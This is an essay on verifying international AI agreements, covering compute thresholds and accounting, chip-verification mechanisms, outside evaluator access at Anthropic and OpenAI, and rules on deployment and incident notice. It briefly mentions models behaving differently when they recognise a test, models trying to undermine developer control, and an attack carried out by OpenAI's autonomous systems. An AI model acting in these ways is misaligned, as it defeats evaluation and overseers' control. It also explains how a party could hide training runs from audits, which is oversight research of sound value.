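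The uncertainties in an outsider's estimate multiply. Suppose an outsider has the right chip count but knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, that the run lasted between 60 and 120 days, and that it used at least half the chips. The total could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26. The outsider could be confident that the developer had to notify the EU, and fairly confident that the run stayed under California's threshold.

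The number format makes this worse. Many chips calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. If 10^15 is the 16-bit speed and the developer used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the total doubles to about 1.2 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold. The building and its electricity bill would look the same with either format.

### Making the hours add up

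Compute accounting tries to replace such guesses with an audit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the job of verification in two. Inspectors have to check that the uses of compute a party has declared are permitted, and also that there are no large uses it hasn't declared. For known data centres, the party can help with both by showing that permitted work took up all their large-scale capacity. (Hidden data centres are a separate problem.) In outline it works like this:

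1. The party declares its data centres and the chips in them, which fixes the number of chip-hours available.
2. It logs every job, with the model, data and code involved and the chip-hours the job took. It can lodge digital fingerprints of the files and keep the files themselves.
3. A verifier picks some of the jobs and re-runs parts of them on a separate cluster that both sides trust. The same code and data should produce the same result in about the time claimed.
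4. Power meters or other sensors give an independent estimate of how much work the chips did, to compare with the log.
5. The verifier adds up the confirmed jobs. If the hours left over are too few for a forbidden training run, the party has made its case.

In the worked example, 20,000 chips over 90 days provide 43.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a hidden run of 10^25 operations would need about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 16% of the total. A cheating party would have to falsify that much of its log, so even light checking should expose it. If the verifier re-ran twenty randomly chosen pieces of the log, and a re-run always exposed a false entry, the party would escape detection only 3% of the time. An observer who was initially 50% confident that a party was complying could be 97% confident after it passed.

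The same audit is far weaker against a large company. A million chips running for a year provide 8.76 billion chip-hours, and a secret run of 10^26 operations would use less than 1% of them. Twenty spot checks would miss it 85% of the time, so a company that passed them all would raise the observer's confidence only from 50% to 54%. The verifier would need about 440 checks to match the earlier result.

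A careful cheat would claim that each real job took slightly longer than it did, rather than invent whole jobs, and use the time it saved. If re-runs and power meters can only confirm a job's length to within 5%, the owner of a million chips could hide about 6 × 10^26 operations a year this way. Baker and colleagues list several pieces of research needed to close this gap, including ways to estimate how efficiently a given job could have run and to detect code written to fool a partial re-run.

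### Mechanisms for checking chips

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features in the chips. Two rely on devices attached to the chips, which either intercept the data passing between them or take physical measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The personnel-based layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. The hardware layers could probably be circumvented until research on them has made substantial progress.

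*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers similar topics but focuses more on how soon each mechanism could work and how much access it needs.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness | What the host has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site holds, and that they stay there | Available now | Foreigners inside the data centre |
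| Location checks by the chips themselves | Roughly where each chip is | Needs new chips or an added processor, and better security | Very little |
| Re-running declared jobs | Whether the log is true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Sending sensitive code and data there |
| Classifying work by power use | What kind of job is running | Difficult against a determined cheat | Little, or temporary access to code to make it work better |
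| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | That the chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology | Physical access and less flexible chips, but no access to code |
| Tamper-proof devices beside each chip (FlexHEGs) | Whether a chip's memory matches the declared job | Under two years to design and test, by their 2024 estimate | A guard on the host's own hardware |
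| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Well established in other fields | Outsiders talking to its staff |

The location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 km away. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in another machine and make the chip seem to be somewhere it isn't.

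Unlike most measures, the limit on data flow makes a violation difficult instead of reporting it. Chips have to exchange far more data during training than they do to answer a user in text. If inspectors seal 128 chips into a group with a fast network inside and only a slow connection to the outside, the group can still serve customers but is nearly useless for a large training run. The host keeps its code secret, and the inspectors don't have to interpret any logs. But an honest developer has to decide in advance which of its chips it will never need for training, which is a sacrifice for a company whose plans change every few months.

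The mechanisms that reveal least about the host are mostly not ready, and the ones that are ready require people on site. This doesn't worry Scher and Thiergart much, because more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Governments frightened enough to sign a serious treaty may grant that access, and the Soviet Union did eventually let inspectors in. A company under a voluntary pledge has much less reason to agree. But Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheat is a state with large resources. A company that wanted to fake its logs would have to deceive its own engineers, its cloud provider and its accountants, any of whom might talk, so weaker methods would be more effective against a company than against a state.

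### The trouble with a fixed threshold

A threshold in operations is useful only if the number of operations used to train a model helps predict how dangerous it might be, and that relationship keeps shifting. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and tests on a single scale of ability to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that developers get about six times more out of the same compute each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched a year later with about 1.7 × 10^25, and after some fifteen months with less than 10^25, below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is an average, and not every developer knows all the techniques behind these gains. But if it is roughly right, a threshold meant to catch a particular level of ability would have to fall sixfold every year.

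Regulators are under pressure to raise the computing threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. A regulator that raises its threshold to keep its workload manageable exempts models as capable as the ones it used to examine.

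In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

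If so, most of those models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic probably remains covered, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold, but duties that attach to each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the rest. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition. A State of California listing, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline, with a new review every year. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether outsiders could verify that a model falls under the law, which they mostly can't do at present.

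The disclosure also shows how far off outside estimates can be. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates like these on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. After the disclosure, he halved that figure and changed his earlier guesses about the number format and model size to fit.

A company trying to avoid the threshold would probably stop just short of it, as Russia did when it announced 12,700 troops. Anthropic's models don't seem to fit that pattern, since many used considerably less than 10^26. Efficiency is a likelier explanation for their lower computing use. But Anthropic gave only an upper limit, not a figure for each model, so outsiders can't check whether the models cluster just below the threshold.

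In *backslashN's Shortform*, the discussion that Nesov joined, backslashN (2026) called the news really bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some proposals assume that governments can watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If such a model needs less compute than people thought, governments would have to watch smaller clusters too, and there are many more of them. Another participant concluded that covert projects would be easier, so an agreed pause couldn't last as long.

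### Why total compute still matters

Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0, an earlier version of its strongest public model, took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods cut the requirement to a third, matching it would still take 10^26, and matching its successor would take more. This is a fair point about the present, but by Ho and colleagues' estimate it holds for only a year or two for any given level of capability.

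A better argument is that efficiency doesn't make compute less valuable to those who have it. A developer with ten times as many chips can use the same efficient methods on all of them. Finding those methods also takes many experiments, which run on the same chips. Kaplan, whose disclosure badly weakened the threshold, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending supports this. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

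That bill also shows how little of a company's compute a threshold on single runs can capture. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations on the chips in the worked example would cost about $174 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent in those three months. The rest went to uses such as experiments, failed runs and serving customers. A party that wanted to evade a limit on training runs could use that other 98% to spread its work over many smaller runs, much as Russia declared one large exercise as several.

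The reply justifies reporting total compute, but it justifies a fixed threshold for each training run only as a crude filter. Heim and Koessler claimed no more than that for the threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They wanted it to identify models that deserve notification and closer examination, and the examination would then determine what precautions to take. They also expected regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. It is acceptable for a filter to catch some harmless models, and the greater danger now is that it misses capable ones.

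Several recent proposals would have companies report how they divide all their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, publish the shares and have an independent auditor check the result. In their hypothetical example, a company spends 64% on research that makes models more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, while 7% of its chips sit idle. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a voluntary snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let embedded outsiders monitor such figures. A California bill would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving developers may devote to AI that improves itself, and would require them to file monthly safety reports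 for independent verification (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

A company can evade this kind of report by relabelling its work, though not by splitting a run into pieces, because every piece goes into the total. A cap on capabilities research gives a company a strong incentive to call a project safety work or product development, and the description will often be partly true. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would avoid the problem. They prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can still use compute for safety research, but they would err toward counting doubtful cases as capabilities work.

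Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, the method could still show whether capabilities research takes up 20% or 64%. But on a fleet of a million chips, the same error would leave room for several secret runs above 10^26 FLOP each year.

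### How compute reports do on the five tests

A cheating company can report a false total with almost no effort, writing 9 × 10^25 when the true figure is 1.1 × 10^26, and an honest company files the same paperwork. The false figure does give investigators something to contradict, and an employee who knows the real number may disclose it. But unless someone can inspect the records, a reported total should barely change an observer's view of whether the company is honoring the agreement. Compute accounting is better evidence, because only a cheating company has to fake its logs or leave computing hours unexplained.

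Outsiders can check chips and sites far better than they can check training runs. This suggests that an agreement should start by having parties report how many chips they have and where, even though legislators usually ask about the operations per run. Observers can compare a declared chip count with sales records and power supply within weeks, and may well catch a party that reports only half its chips.

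The EU's notice can arrive early enough to be useful. A provider that planned the run in the worked example would have to notify within two weeks of the start, with eleven weeks of training left. Annual reports would be too slow, because a company could start and finish that run between two of them. Even quarterly reports, which the Commerce Department once proposed, might arrive just as a 90-day run ended. Chip purchases give much earlier warning, but they show only what a party could do.

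None of this covers undeclared chips, and that weakness gets worse every year as rising efficiency allows secret sites to be smaller.

Honest developers have something to lose from disclosure. When OpenAI published how its models' performance in early training had improved over time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Rivals who compared a model's exact compute figure with its abilities would similarly learn how efficient its developer has become. A company could publish only a range, as Anthropic in effect did, and give an auditor the exact figure. Rivals would then learn little, and the auditor could still notice if one run after another ended at 9.8 × 10^25. Re-running jobs is harder to make acceptable because it puts a developer's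 code and data on someone else's machines. Scher and Thiergart call a computing centre that rival states both trust "a tall order".

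## Giving outsiders access to test models

An observer can use records of computing power to estimate how much computation went into a model, but can learn very little from them about what the model will do. If an agreement limits dangerous abilities or requires safeguards against misuse, somebody has to test the models. Developers do most of this testing themselves. Evaluation access lets outsiders repeat the tests, add their own, or examine the developer's methods.

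Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could arguably keep that pledge by giving evaluators anything from a week with a chatbot to desks in its research department.

### Five levels of access

| Level | What outsiders get | A claim they can test | What they can't see |
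|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, with its filters | The product refuses to help with a listed task | Unreleased models, and abilities behind the filters |
| Early access | A version of the model before release | The new model is no more dangerous than the last one | What the developer changes afterwards |
| Safeguards removed | The model without its filters or its training to refuse | The model lacks a dangerous ability | How the developer uses the model internally |
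| Weights and internal records | A copy of the model, or training logs, test results and drafts | The developer's public account matches its own records | Anything the developer didn't record or hand over |
| Staff inside the company | Desks, company laptops and conversations with employees | The developer follows its own safety procedures | Projects and sites that nobody mentions to them |

At every level, it is easier to refute a claim than to confirm it. One working recipe for a nerve agent disproves the claim that a model can't provide one. A long run of failed attempts to get a recipe is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000. An evaluator who runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing the misbehavior, but it would occur many times a day in a popular product. Models may also behave differently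 when they recognise a test.

Evaluators ask for a version without safeguards because a refusal is ambiguous. A model may not explain how to grow a dangerous virus because it lacks the information, or because its training and filters block the answer. The difference matters if someone might steal the weights or get around the filters.

With the weights, an evaluator can train the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally display, and a second evaluator can repeat the test later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model host Hugging Face, that evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the harness, the surrounding software that lets a model act as an agent. A better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

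Early access is now fairly routine. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside evaluators of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final release candidates. It listed the American and British government institutes among those it had worked with.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. Such tests could not have caught the attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems carried out on Hugging Face in 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, and an evaluator can't learn by questioning a model whether, for example, the company's monitoring covers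 every copy its staff are running.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, but the two companies then acted rather differently.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require cuts only in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model design, according to a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly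 whether it thinks a cut was justified, but EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what falls into these categories.

OpenAI signed up four organisations in November and gave each a narrower task, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR is examining misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers.

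The table compares these terms with the powers of governments.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | How long it lasts | Who may publish | Who may cut or delay | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Ongoing; the first assessment took eleven weeks | METR | Anthropic, in preset categories | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, on four agreed questions | Four months | Apollo, in two reports | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, by not renewing it |
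| METR at OpenAI | METR, within one training run | Two assessments planned | METR | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, by not renewing it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, using models and records that OpenAI approves | Six weeks | Transluce, on released models only | OpenAI, for non-public information | OpenAI, by not renewing it |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire, on an agreed topic | Open-ended | Goodfire | OpenAI, for confidential information | Either side |
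| US and UK institutes | The institute, on models the company supplies | Usually some weeks around a release | The institute; companies also summarise results | Depends on the agreement | Either side |
| European Commission | The Commission, or experts it appoints | As long as the Commission decides | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | The Commission | The Commission |

The American and British institutes test models under voluntary agreements. Those that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US institute in August 2024 cover major new models before and after release. Governments can bring classified knowledge about weapons to these tests, while private evaluators usually can't. But the institutes depend on the company to supply the model, and either side can withdraw.

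The Commission, by contrast, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. If it can't tell from a provider's documents whether the provider complies, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. This is the only arrangement in the table that resembles a demanded inspection in Cold War Europe, while the others are closer to inviting observers. The process is slow, though, because the Commission has to state its reasons and set a deadline. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may be unable to inspect a model that a developer uses only internally.

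### A modest promise and a larger one

Critics soon compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

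Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees with the critics about the facts. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge. That seems right. The Accord asks for a partnership with independent evaluators, and OpenAI now has four. Altman's pledge was deeper, in Downs and colleagues' sense, and OpenAI hasn't kept it so far. But it is too early to call the pledge broken, because these are pilots, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with broader access in early 2027.

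### When access costs a cheat more

Both an honest developer and one that is breaking the agreement can invite evaluators. The invitation is riskier for the one breaking the agreement only if the evaluators can choose what to examine, publish unfavorable findings, and confirm that the model they test is the one in use.

The inspection example from earlier shows how much each condition matters. Hosting the evaluators lowers the cheat's payoff by 4 and exposure lowers it by 30, while being trusted raises it by 15. Suppose unrestricted evaluators would find and publish the cheat's problem 60% of the time. The expected loss from giving access is then 22, more than the 15 gained from trust, so the cheat keeps them out. If the cheat can steer them away from the problem half the time, the chance of exposure drops to 30% and the expected loss to 13, so it lets them in. It would do the same if it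 could suppress half of all bad findings or show the evaluators a cleaner model half the time.

With all three loopholes together, a cheating developer has a 7.5% chance of being exposed. A clean report would then raise an observer's confidence in the developer from 50% to only 52%, compared with 71% if even a cheating developer let evaluators in and placed no limits on their work.

None of the voluntary arrangements fully meets the first condition. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run. Transluce will partly remedy this by reporting what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A developer that was cheating would then be unable to keep its refusal of an awkward request private.

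Apollo has a similar remedy for limits on what it can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

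Such notices are useful, but honest developers also have secrets. If 60% of honest developers and 80% of cheats would remove important evidence from a report, learning that a developer did so should lower an observer's confidence that the developer is honest from 50% to only 43%.

The third condition gets less attention than the other two. A developer can change a model, its filters or its harness after outsiders have tested it. Once the model is public, evaluators can repeat their questions and look for differences. If they have the weights, they can also compare a digital fingerprint of their copy with one from the company's servers. To check a model that only the company's staff use, they would need access to the company's systems. Transluce will see at least one such model, but it has agreed not to publish results about it and can send them only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's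 board.

### What evaluators have found

The best published evidence comes from METR's work at Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. METR published its original criticism alongside an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

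METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public material METR had from an earlier review, including five passages missing from a published report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The second case involved more access. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe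 from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public statement sounded more confident than the private one, which matters more than the tiny difference between 1.97 and 2. Nobody could have discovered this difference in confidence by testing a model.

METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, which METR began in August, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is much broader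 than the categories it announced in October.

Redactions mattered less in an earlier exercise. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject, since competitors would learn much more from how Anthropic speeds up its research than from whether its agents misbehave.

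METR agreed both times that the risk was low, so neither finding gave Anthropic much reason to hold a model back. But outside testing did change a product in 2025, when the US institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that access is useful but weaker evidence of honesty, because any company wants to know about a flaw that hackers could use. A company gives up more when it lets outsiders publish that its report was careless or too confident, as Anthropic did.

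### Rivals as testers

A competitor has a strong incentive to look for flaws. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. VentureBeat reports that the reasoning models generally resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, and that OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic said that no single team could think of every situation worth testing.

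Early in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for vulnerabilities and other dangers. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September, when OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategy in response to fears among employees and others. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have tested the other's commercial models through their API, without access to unreleased models, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

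The plan reached the contract stage and then collapsed. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, blames a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. The companies' position does look like a trap, since each would have been helping its closest competitor find its weaknesses, and neither had to sign. The clause about data suggests that they also worried about copying, because a developer can train a model on a rival's answers.

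The agreement would have been shallow even if the two companies had signed it. Anyone with an account can already query a commercial model, so the agreement would mainly have added permission to attack it and a duty to cooperate. Outsiders still could not have tested any claim about the models the companies were using internally.

### Who picks the evaluator, and who depends on whom

A developer that chooses its own evaluators can choose friendly ones. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a critic. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and describes Goodfire's role as close to contract work. But Goodfire reportedly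 turned the offer down, and Mowshowitz considers all four organisations good choices.

Companies also choose which evaluators get good terms. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation that found both companies had sought control over what outside auditors could publish. Anthropic admitted that it approves the reports of its newer evaluators, so METR's freedom may not extend to everyone who tests Anthropic's models.

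Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks even METR is too dependent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

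The objection that outside evaluators lack authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but it can send them home, which a bank cannot do with its examiners. Money is less of a problem, since METR took no payment for its assessment at Anthropic apart from free use of the models, and Transluce is also working unpaid. But evaluators have little to publish without access, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism of the company that grants it.

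METR's record counts against the strongest version of this worry. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic gave it more access a few months later. But a company could tolerate those criticisms, and nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a valuable model is too dangerous to use.

A government could remove much of the evaluators' dependence by choosing and paying them, as the Commission can when it appoints experts. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

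### Secrets

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because evaluators can leak secrets by accident. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but regards both incidents as near-misses. An evaluator that works for several developers holds secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target.

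Keeping the evidence secret also prevents other researchers from debating it and developing standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this work is needed because the science of whether humans might lose control of AI is too immature for anyone to simply "verify" that a company is safe. There are no settled methods, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could mark true or false.

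Cotra's point is stronger for broad judgments about risk than for compliance with a specific promise. For example, whether a company tested a model before its staff began using it is a factual question that an auditor can answer from internal records without publishing them. Agreements that rely on evaluators would be better if they contained specific promises that can be checked this way.

### Access and the five tests

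Granting access to a public interface is almost equally easy for honest developers and cheats, so it barely helps tell them apart. A cheat has considerably more to lose by letting evaluators choose their own questions, talk to any employee and comment on redactions. By that measure, METR's arrangement at Anthropic is better evidence of honesty than any of the pilots at OpenAI. Like compulsory disclosure, access required by law, as in the EU, is informative mainly when a company refuses it.

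The public cannot check most of what embedded evaluators find, so it has to trust METR's summary instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favorable answer. A second evaluator with the same access would help more, particularly if the company hadn't chosen it.

A weakness of outside assessments is that they can arrive late. METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models appeared on 5 November, almost four months later, when the company had presumably moved on to newer ones. Apollo's work at OpenAI could be more timely because it covers training and internal use as they happen. But the agreement would have to let Apollo raise an alarm before it finishes its reports, and require someone to act on it.

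Evaluators mostly see what their host chooses to show them. The one advantage embedded staff have over other testers is that a colleague may mention an undocumented project, which is why the rule about pre-approved employees matters so much. Even with complete freedom, two or three people could follow only a small part of a large company's work, and they would learn nothing about a secret site or a rival that invites no evaluators.

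The burden on honest developers seems manageable. Four large companies showed METR their internal models early in 2026, and two of them went further in the autumn. They resisted publication far more than access, so an agreement could provide for wide access and limited publication, as long as someone the company doesn't control receives the full report. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is more than most evaluators can offer, but the foundation is still affiliated with OpenAI.

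## Notice of deployments and incidents

Outsiders can't ask to test a model they have never heard of. Under the Vienna rules, states had to announce large exercises 42 days ahead, which gave others time to send observers. An AI developer can give notice when it releases a model to the public, when its own staff start using it, and when something goes wrong. Lawmakers have focused on public release, which outsiders would notice anyway.

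Developers often use their strongest models in-house before they sell them. An engineer may give such a model access to source code, passwords and computing clusters that no customer could provide, sometimes without the public product's filters. If the model can speed up AI research, it will do so first inside the company. Suppose a developer lets its staff use a model from 10 February and releases it on 1 June. An observer who relies on the release report learns of the model 111 days after staff began using it.

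### What California requires

SB 53 covers release, internal use and incidents, but treats them differently. AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Internal use is therefore not deployment under this law, although it counts as deployment elsewhere in AI policy.

Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before or at its release. Most of the required contents are simple, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. All of this must be consistent with the company's published safety framework. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. A dispute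 over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex arose in early 2026 because outsiders could compare the release with the company's framework.

A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses. No rule requires it to announce that staff have started using a new model. In the example above, a summary sent at the end of March would arrive 49 days after internal use began. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so the public never sees them. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators deliberately removed an earlier version's requirement to publicly disclose risk assessments for internally used models. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

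Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. The law doesn't require the report to give the date of discovery, even though the 15 days start then. A company that barely monitors its models may discover incidents late and still meet the deadline.

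The legal database Counsel Stack's copy of the incident rules from May 2026 matches the enacted text. The rules cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law encourages reports for smaller models but doesn't require them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less computation than the threshold, so Anthropic may not have to report incidents involving those models.

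### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. For each model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the company has to describe the model, the tests and the safeguards, and justify its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first.

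The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines apply to the first report, and the company can send details later.

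| Notice | California's SB 53 | EU code | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Public report, at or before release | Report to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Whether California's report appeared on time |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, every three months by default | No notice that purely internal use has begun | Almost nothing, unless staff or evaluators talk |
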